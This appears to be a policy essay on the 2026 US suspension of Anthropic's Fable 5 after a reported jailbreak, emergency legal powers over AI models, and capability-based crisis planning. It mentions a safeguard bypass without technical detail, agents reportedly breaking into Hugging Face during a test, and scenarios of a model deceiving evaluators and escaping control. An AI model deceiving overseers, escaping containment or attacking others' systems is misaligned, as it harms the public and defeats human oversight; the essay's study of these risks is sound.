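The reported trigger was a finding by Amazon security researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the letter came at the end of a 24-hour scramble. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon's motives are hard to guess.

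David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said he was describing what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. By his account, the flaw was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets his account beside the company's. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also denied any link between the controls and Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration.

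Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had uncovered only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from China, and all of them succeeded.

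Both sides therefore agree that the researchers got past a safeguard. They disagree about whether this gave attackers anything new, and no independent tester seems to have published an answer. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, relays a claim by an unnamed White House official that the NSA verified Amazon's findings. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, says officials cited the NSA's review as "proof" in calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither account explains what the NSA checked. The agency could have confirmed that the method worked without trying the same task on other models.

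The evidence on the other side isn't independent either. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed out of proportion to Amazon's report, but Anthropic had shown her the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI (now CAISSI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of the government's tests.

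The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the letter covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

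The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes the withdrawal letter, which Reuters saw. In it, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

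One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because its programmers in Canada had lost access. The Californian company, which makes software for lawyers, asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic did not join the case. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case once the restriction ended. The court therefore never decided whether the directive was lawful.

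### Assessing and restricting

Officials need two powers in an emergency. The power to assess lets them obtain a model, test it and get answers from its developer. The power to restrict lets them make the developer change the model, limit who can use it or withdraw it. Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, argues that Congress has to create both because having only one would be dangerous or useless.

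In June the Commerce Department already had both. It includes CAISI, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. CEPA says American and British testers had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The obvious step was for Lutnick to ask his testers on Friday whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. He may have done so, but no public account mentions it.

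Officials who can restrict a model but haven't assessed it don't know how much to restrict it, so they are likely to choose the most restrictive measure to be safe. They also don't know when to lift the restriction, because that requires judging whether the fix works.

A government that can only assess, like Britain's, has the opposite problem. Developers usually act on its testers' findings because fixing a weakness is cheap and improves the product, but they will be least willing to act when the right remedy is to withdraw a model that earns billions. If Sacks's account is correct, officials in Washington first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and didn't get one.

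A power to restrict also has physical limits. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran on computers under its control. If a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer won't remove copies that others have already made. Lutnick could not restrict Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model in Anthropic's comparison. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, the order on Fable 5 took a tool away from defenders while determined attackers had a substitute.

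### Export controls

The government had to use export controls in June because no American law was written for emergencies involving AI models. Export controls let Commerce require a licence before anyone sends a listed product or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export under the "deemed export" rule. Commerce normally publishes a new control as a regulation, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and can stay confidential. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

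Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

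Lawyers doubt that either covers a hosted model, meaning one that customers use over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreign customer's question with Fable 5 is not a "release" of technology, because the customer doesn't see the weights or the source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as one. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

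The letter was also much broader than the military intelligence regulation, which names particular countries. The letter covered every foreigner, including Legion's Canadian programmers.

The government can argue that foreign laboratories can use access to distil a model, which may eventually transfer some of the technology. Rozenshtein also suggests that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, for example, equipment for cyber attacks. But the letter named the models, not any type of answer. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay, which both deal with the letter's wording, are more doubtful.

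Even if a court accepted the government's reading, export controls would be a poor tool for most emergencies because they apply only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the June letter would have left Fable 5 available to an American criminal and cut off a British hospital's security team. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the company couldn't tell foreign users from Americans and wanted a total shutdown. If so, the order worked only because Anthropic had no record of its users' nationality, and other developers may have one.

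### Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so remote access is less of an obstacle under IEEPA than under export law.

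But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the act through the Berman Amendment, and a model's answers look a lot like information. The requirement of a foreign threat also limits the act's use. It would be met if Chinese intelligence officers were using an American model, but probably not if an American company's own agents had escaped from a test and were damaging American networks.

Recent case law makes the act riskier still. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the administration had imposed under IEEPA. Rasser says the major questions doctrine was central to that decision. Under this doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The power to switch off a widely used AI model could well qualify, and Legion argued this in its complaint.

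The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials could use these powers to make a cloud company give a testing body several thousand chips by the weekend, or to make a developer serve the defenders of a power grid first.

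Using the act to take a model away from the public would be much harder to justify. A president could argue that allocating a service includes denying it to some people. However, the act does not allow these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without a finding that the material is scarce and critical to national defence. Fable 5 was not scarce, since Anthropic could sell it to any paying customer.

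The act also lets the government demand information from industry, which can help officials assess a model. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. Some critics thought this went beyond the industrial surveys Congress had in mind, but the courts never settled the matter because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* counts the reporting scheme among the discarded tools that could have revealed the risks the Trump administration was reacting to in June.

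### A power made for the job: aviation

American aviation law includes a purpose-built emergency power. The FAA can issue an order immediately, without the usual notice, when its head believes an emergency affecting air safety requires it. The agency must then begin a formal proceeding about the emergency straight away.

The law is most precise about orders that suspend or revoke a certificate, such as an airline's permission to operate. Ordinarily, the holder can keep flying while it appeals. An emergency order takes effect at once, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must decide within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order is on hold until the appeal is over. The NTSB has 60 days to decide the full appeal, and either side can then go to a federal court.

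The FAA has similar powers over types of aircraft. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until their operators had inspected them. It approved an inspection method on 24 January, and airlines returned each aircraft to service once it had passed. The approval also took 18 days, but the FAA grounded only aircraft that might have the fault and told operators from the start what they had to do.

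An AI safety body could copy the FAA's procedure more easily than it could match the FAA's certainty, for two reasons. First, the FAA had certified the aircraft's design before airlines carried passengers in it, so its engineers knew what a sound panel should look like, whereas no government has an agreed standard for a sound AI model. Second, a loose panel is a fault no matter who operates the aircraft, but the same answer from Fable 5 might help a hospital repair its network or help an intruder break into it.

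### Rasser's timetable and graded remedies

In July 2026 Rasser proposed an independent security review agency, created by statute and built around CAISI. It would examine every frontier model for 30 days before release, the kind of compulsory gate that Executive Order 14409 disclaims. It could also open an emergency review in response to a credible and urgent threat, with deadlines at each stage.

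Within 72 hours, the agency would check one specific claim against its existing baselines and issue a temporary order if the check confirmed the claim. Independent experts would then validate the finding. The agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days, and any order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The burden of proof would stay with the government throughout, and the courts could review the result.

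The remedy would depend on the finding. The first two columns below give Rasser's scheme, and the third applies it to June.

| Finding | Remedy | What it might have meant in June |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | Fable 5 stays on sale while Anthropic trains its new filter |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditional deployment, narrower access, more logging | Fable 5 stays on sale, but only vetted customers can use it for security work |
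| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes | Fable 5 leaves general sale, while approved defenders keep Mythos 5 |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies | Anthropic shuts both models down |

If the review had begun when Lutnick's letter arrived, the first judgment would have been due by 5:21 p.m. on Monday, 15 June. The written determination would have been due on 12 July, or on 15 July if the 30 days ran from the temporary order. Commerce lifted the actual restriction on 30 June, so a temporary order could have lasted almost two weeks longer.

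The timetable would not have started the restriction any sooner either, because the government acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon and Rasser's agency would have taken up to three days more. His scheme would mainly have changed how much the government restricted. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, the agency would have asked for a patch, and Legion's programmers would have been at work on Monday. If Sacks was right, Fable 5 would have gone off sale, but the agency could have kept Mythos 5 available to approved defenders from 15 June. The defenders actually got it back on 26 June, 11 days later.

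Speed does matter in one respect, because a judgment within 72 hours would have given everyone an early answer to the disputed question and could have ended a mistaken restriction then. A weakness in Rasser's proposal is that the temporary order comes after the review, and three days is much too long to wait if attackers are already using a model to shut down hospitals.

A **holding order** would fill the gap by letting an official restrict the model immediately for at most 72 hours. The restriction would end automatically unless the review supported it. In June, this would have allowed the same shutdown on Friday evening but required the government to show its evidence by Monday. A mistaken shutdown would have lasted at most three days instead of 18.

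### Starting an emergency

Rasser gives a single agency the power to open a review, judge the claim and order the remedy. This is quick, but developers may be less frank with evaluators who can take their products off the market. Alternatively, the testing body could certify what the model can do, and a named official elsewhere, such as the Commerce Secretary, could sign the order. This adds a step, and the official might ignore the testers. To prevent that, the statute could bar the official from choosing a harsher remedy than the certified finding supports, while allowing a milder one.

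A holding order would have to be an exception, since it may be needed before there is a finding. Two officials from different departments could sign it together, with deputies available at any hour in case either official can't be reached.

The law also has to define what counts as evidence. A jailbreak can't be enough, because Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present. If every one of them justified an order, the emergency would never end. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal scores four things:

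- how far it takes the user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The first item would have settled most of the argument in June. The scale comes from the companies it would apply to, and they have good reason to want one that treats most findings as minor, so the testing body should decide on the final version and do the scoring itself. The scale would also need to cover emergencies that don't involve a jailbreak, such as an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks other people's computers. In those cases the evidence would be the damage so far and whether the developer can still stop the agent.

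The company should have a chance to respond before the order if there is time, or immediately afterwards if there isn't. A separate dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows why. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled the label unlawful. She found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if asked, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

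In June, Amodei did at least get to speak to officials. The AI Daily Brief describes three calls on the Friday afternoon, in which he asked for more time and more information. But he couldn't easily rebut evidence he hadn't seen in writing.

### Ending it

Officials gave two different conditions for ending the June restriction. Sacks said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could act on only the first condition. An order should therefore state what would end it, who will check whether that has happened, and when it expires if nobody checks.

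An expiry date needs protection against abuse. A developer could withhold logs and wait for the deadline, so the countdown should pause while the developer refuses to cooperate. The government might extend a restriction by announcing a new flaw every month, so a second order about the same model should require new evidence and approval from someone who did not sign the first.

Who can renew an emergency matters a great deal. Under IEEPA the president can renew one each year with a notice, and successive presidents have kept the emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is stricter. Ministers can make emergency regulations when there is a threat of serious damage and existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after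 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, for which it had Parliament pass a separate law.

The British act might already allow ministers to restrict an AI model in a crisis, since its definition of an emergency includes disruption of communications and of supplies of money, food and energy. Ministers would have to show that the restriction was proportionate, and a narrow jailbreak with no sign of an attack would hardly justify one.

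### Getting a court to decide in time

Courts often take longer to rule than an emergency lasts. After the Pentagon's action in February, Anthropic waited 27 days for a preliminary injunction and six months for a ruling. The June restriction lasted 18 days. American judges usually do not rule on a restriction that has already ended, although they make an exception for short-lived measures that are likely to recur. The government could therefore impose a series of brief shutdowns without having to defend any of them in court.

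Export controls make this worse because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that the evidence was weak. Legion might have won by arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers, without the court considering whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

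The aviation deadlines would work better, with 48 hours to ask for a review and five days for an answer. The reviewer would need clearance to see classified evidence. Such a review is possible, since judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already review secret wiretaps. The attorney general can start surveillance in an emergency without the court's approval, but must apply for it within seven days. The court usually hears only from the government, whereas an AI company would need its own cleared lawyer to argue the other side.

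Customers should be able to appeal as well. Anthropic didn't challenge the June directive and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve it. It needed the government's permission to sell its newest products, so negotiating made sense. Legion wasn't part of those negotiations, and it told the court that each day of the restriction threatened its survival.

Different courts may also disagree about national security. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, but a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude the company's models from its supply chain, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. A statute for AI emergencies should name one court, so that the parties don't spend the start of an emergency arguing about where to sue.

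### Will officials use the power too often?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for AI companies whenever someone claims to have found a flaw. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, shared this worry, telling Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* that the next target could be another company, like OpenAI. The August ruling gives this fear some support. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon acted in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. That finding does not establish that the June directive was also retaliation, and no court has said it was.

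Rasser replies that refusing to create a power didn't prevent the shutdown. Officials found an old law and used it without deadlines, published reasons or an independent check. This argument is convincing but incomplete, because a new statute would leave export controls and IEEPA in place. An administration in a hurry could still choose whichever law had the fewest requirements. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict everyone's access to a hosted model, without changing ordinary sanctions or controls on model weights.

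A statute would have less effect on informal pressure. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. The government issued no order, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, it knew what could happen to a company that refused. Requiring officials to record such requests and report them to Congress would be a partial remedy.

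Officials can also use a power too late. In March 2019 the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for three days after its second fatal crash in five months, while regulators in Europe and China grounded it. The FAA had the authority and the engineers to act sooner, but it was waiting for data that linked the two accidents. Narrow, temporary orders might also reduce such delays, since an official who can restrict one function of a model for three days has less reason to hesitate than one who must shut the model down worldwide.

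### Is 72 hours long enough?

Developers spend months testing their own models, and 72 hours is too short to repeat that work. Rasser answers that the agency would only triage a claim, and he cites CAISI's more than 40 evaluations as evidence that this can work. Those evaluations show that baselines exist, but not that anyone has used them to settle a dispute in 72 hours.

In June, the evaluators had to give a handful of programming tasks to other models and compare the answers. Three days would probably have been enough for that, and Anthropic said it had done some of it by Friday evening. Establishing that the same method didn't unlock anything worse would have taken longer, because failing to find something in three days doesn't prove that it isn't there. The first judgment should make clear which of these two questions it answers.

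Biology is harder to test, because evaluators can't grow a dangerous organism to find out whether a model's instructions work. They would have to rely on a few cleared specialists, who may disagree. In such a case the agency might justifiably block answers on one subject for the full 30 days, since most customers wouldn't notice.

Some first judgments will be wrong, and when most claims are harmless, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a testing body receives 100 urgent claims a year, two of them dangerous, and its 72-hour check is right 95% of the time for both dangerous and harmless claims. On average, it would catch 1.9 of the two dangerous cases but also flag 4.9 of the 98 harmless ones, so about seven in ten of its alarms would be false.

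A second, equally accurate check by people who hadn't seen the first result would cut false alarms from 4.9 to about 0.25 a year and still catch 1.8 of the dangerous cases. These numbers are invented, and two teams using the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. But the numbers support Rasser's requirement for independent validation and are a reason to keep the first remedy mild unless an attack is already under way.

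## What should be prepared before an emergency comes?

A testing body can check an urgent claim in 72 hours only if it already has the tests, staff and contacts it needs. It can't prepare for everything, so it needs a way to choose what to prepare first. Governments mostly choose by ranking threats. An alternative is **capability-based planning**, in which planners identify functions that would help in many different crises and prepare those first.

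### Ranking threats

Planners rank threats by multiplying the estimated likelihood of each one by the harm they estimate it would do. Suppose one kind of cyber attack has a 20% chance of happening each year and would cost £2 billion, which gives an expected cost of £400 million a year. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might cost £100 billion. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected cost is £1 billion a year and the threat goes to the top of the list, but at 0.01% the expected cost is only £10 million and the threat falls too low on the list to get attention.

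*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody knows which is closest. The British government's National Security Risk Assessment avoids the problem by excluding emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The government also treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as a possible emergency in itself.

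Even a correct ranking may not help much, because a government can name the right threat and still make the wrong preparations.

### Britain's pandemic plans

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and many people thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. After Covid-19, Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, led a public inquiry into what had gone wrong. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with a single type of pandemic. Planners had paid too little attention to a testing and contact-tracing system that could expand quickly. The government virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived, and nobody had ever properly tested it, according to a statement from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The National (2024) puts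 British deaths at about 230,000, though nobody can say how many of them better plans would have prevented.

Some experts dispute Hallett's verdict. Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, told the Science Media Centre that the idea of preparing for flu instead of Covid made little sense to him. Another expert who commented there thought the 2011 plans were just as unfit for flu. If so, which virus the planners chose mattered less than how they planned to respond. NHS Providers (2024), which represents English hospital trusts, reports that the inquiry found planners had concentrated on coping with the disease instead of stopping its spread.

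The same could happen with AI. A government might correctly expect criminals to use a model to attack hospitals, but prepare only by arranging for developers to cut off access. That wouldn't stop criminals who run a downloaded copy.

### An early American study

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how the US government would cope with three imagined emergencies:

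- **Loss of control.** A company uses a new model to automate its own AI research, which speeds up tenfold. Evaluators suspect that the model could deceive them, but managers fear a rival and carry on until they can no longer control it.
- **Theft.** A foreign state steals the weights of a similar model, probably with an insider's help, and runs it without proper safeguards.
- **Biological weapons.** A company publishes the weights of a model that it has trained to refuse dangerous questions. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around the refusals.

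The study found gaps in detection. A company's own employees would probably notice the danger first, and although developers had to report the results of formal safety tests at the time, a worrying discovery made some other way might not have reached the government. The study also found gaps in escalation, or passing a warning up to someone who can act. A junior official might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security.

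The gaps in response existed partly because few officials had thought about such cases. But Wasil and colleagues also concluded that very little would work once other people had copied a model's weights, so they recommend preventing theft and publication. Only the loss-of-control case has a detailed emergency response, in which the government stops development, secures the weights and calls in experts within 48 hours.

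The study made ten recommendations. By late 2026 the government had taken public steps on most of them, though it may have had reasons unrelated to the study, and some of the work may be secret.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Public position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interview developers' staff regularly | The NSA talks to developers often, but has announced no regular interviews |
| Staff a hotline with AI security experts | Companies can report to CAISSI and the NSA, which have announced no such hotline |
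| Put government auditors inside companies | No programme; under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors |
| Create an AI emergency unit | Partly done; the Super Intelligence Force has a much wider remit |
| Increase officials' expertise | Mixed; CAISSI has tested more models but lost staff |
| Write plans for particular emergencies | Begun; the July 2025 AI Action Plan ordered additions to CISA's response playbooks |
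| Hold regular drills | Two exercises in 2024, but no regular series |
| Protect model weights | Begun; a June 2026 memorandum told security agencies to help |
| Clarify which agency does what | Done for the review of cyber capabilities before release, but not for emergencies |
| Coordinate with other countries | Partly done, through the network of testing bodies and a planned channel with China |

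The government knows less about AI safety tests than it did in 2024, because the duty to report them ended in January 2025. The Commerce Department also dropped a proposed rule that would have made the reports routine. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

The study's three scenarios can cover only a small part of what might happen. They involve a model being stolen, published or allowed to take over a research programme, and none of these had happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Officials who had prepared only for those scenarios would have had some useful contacts, but probably no plan for telling a company that its own test was attacking someone.

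### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood. They want to avoid the bias in an earlier American exercise, which derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios. Twelve of these were about terrorism, so the list favoured functions that are useful against terrorists.

Their method starts with four classes of threat and divides each by three two-way distinctions.

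| Threat class | Distinctions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many people have the capability; the harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or doesn't intend the outcome; the user does or doesn't have authority; the system acts alone or with human approval |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; authorised or unauthorised; few or many people have the capability |
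| AI and cyber attacks | Intended or unintended; few or many people have the capability; the system acts alone or with human approval |

Three such distinctions produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations in each class, or 32 in total. The researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and preferred the most severe when several fitted. The paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations are presumably empty.

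They also list 65 capabilities, each consisting of a function and a target. "Contain" and "deployment" together, for instance, mean cutting off a model that people are already using. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions:

- **Applicable (A).** Does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
- **Deployable (D).** Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
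- **Necessary (N).** Would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) ranges from negligible to major. Side effects (X), which the paper calls externalities, range from nothing beyond the money and effort spent to severe harm that may last for years or fall on people who faced little of the original risk.

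A government can apply different rules to the same ratings, depending on what it wants. The "no-regret" rule looks for capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm. For a capability c, it counts the scenarios s that pass three conditions:

No-regret(c) = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". Deployability shows which capabilities a government must build in advance, though it isn't part of the formula. Governments should start now on any capability that has a high no-regret count and that they could seldom improvise.

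### One capability in two scenarios

The paper doesn't print individual ratings, so the ones below are invented. The capability being rated is containing deployment, which here means ordering a developer to cut off access to its model. Both scenarios involve deliberate cyber attacks. In the first, a criminal gang directs a model hosted by one company as it breaks into hospital computer systems. In the second, many gangs run their own copies of a downloaded model, which carries out attacks without human direction.

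| | Hosted model, one gang | Downloaded model, many gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | 1 | 1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | 3 | 1 |
| Necessary (N) | 0 | 0 |
| Side effects (X) | 2 | 2 |
| Deployable (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Meets the no-regret conditions? | Yes | No |

Cutting off the hosted model stops the first gang but disrupts service for honest customers. It isn't strictly necessary, because the developer might agree to find and ban the gang's accounts instead. In the second scenario, the developer can only take down its download page, which inconveniences honest new users and leaves every gang with its copy. The capability therefore has a no-regret count of one out of two.

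Other rules give different answers. A "do-no-harm" rule, which requires an effectiveness score of at least 2 and a side-effects score of 1, would count neither scenario. A "decisive-only" rule, which requires an effectiveness score of 3 and a side-effects score of at most 2, would count the first.

The result also depends heavily on individual judgments. If a rater thought the shutdown would deprive hospitals' own defenders of a vital tool, the first side-effects score might rise to 3, and the no-regret count would fall to zero. The deployability score is just as debatable. The government improvised a shutdown in June 2026, but lawyers doubt it was legal. A rater who shared their doubts would score the capability 0 for deployability, which would be a reason to write a proper emergency power beforehand.

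### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Two forms of coordination came first under nearly every rule: institutional mobilisation (getting the right parts of government working) and joint action with other countries. If the finding holds up, a government can start preparing both before deciding how much risk or harm to accept.

The decisive-only rule was the exception. Institutional mobilisation met it in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment met it in 32%, the highest share. With 28 scenarios, that would be one scenario and nine, respectively. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, but it rarely stops a crisis by itself.

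The raters also judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what was needed and what governments could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62%. It was narrowest for cyber attacks, at 36%, where existing institutions could already do part of the job. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared 11 of those 12 might still fail.

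These results are weak evidence. The research team did the rating itself, and nobody rated any capability more than twice. The team says it considers the ranking tentative. A full assessment would need several experts to rate each of the 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario (65 × 28). Giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral either, because adding five scenarios about biology would make biology count for more in the ranking.

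One of the rating conventions may also favour coordination, because raters assume that any capability used later in the response already exists. They can therefore credit a coordinator for alerting an agency that shuts down the dangerous model, even if no real agency has the power to do so. American officials might coordinate perfectly and then find that none of them can lawfully order the shutdown.

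Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and checking which companies and foreign regulators already have working relationships with officials. These steps are easy enough to be worth taking even on weak evidence. Britain could take them through its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 reviewed all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had critics look for flaws in the results. The assessment would need AI scenarios, but no department is responsible for writing them.

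A scenario library also needs a set date for revision. The American planning scenarios were written in the mid-2000s and kept shaping the national list long after the threats had changed.

### Preparing officials to decide

Officials also have to prepare their own decisions. Egan and colleagues argue that government needs situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Situational awareness means knowing what the newest models can do, which comes mostly from routine testing and contact with developers. Egan and colleagues also propose legal protection for employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. A bill to provide this reached Congress in May 2025 but had made no progress by that November. Winter and Bullock were still calling for such protection in April 2026.

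Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly. An ordinary federal regulation takes two or three years. Egan and colleagues compare this with the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 AI order and the action plan it commissioned. In that time, the length of software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled.

One proposal is a permanent working group, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, that would write policy playbooks. For each kind of danger, a playbook would list the legal powers available, their limits and the people who must approve their use. In June 2026, Commerce officials could have checked such a playbook before sending the letter to Anthropic and learned that export controls might not cover a hosted model. The group would also report to Congress every quarter, so legislators would learn of missing legal powers before a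 crisis.

Egan and colleagues want separate playbooks for containing the damage from AI incidents, and a board to investigate serious incidents afterwards. The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board. It blamed a 2023 breach of government email on avoidable errors at Microsoft, which had misidentified the cause. But the board had part-time members and no power to demand evidence, and it completed only three major investigations before the administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues would give the new board full-time members and the power to subpoena companies.

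Playbooks go out of date unless someone is required to revise them. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and went eight years without a substantial revision. It released a draft update in late 2024 but had not adopted it by November 2025.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, go further. Their strategy of **radical optionality** is to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

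1. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
2. Nobody can yet say what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

If all four are true, waiting for certainty would leave too little time, while detailed rules written today would probably address the wrong problems. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an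 agency can revise the definition faster than a legislature can.

They therefore favour measures that give the government information and skill without restricting companies much, such as reporting duties, better testing, stronger protection for model weights and faster hiring. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for because the stakes are high.

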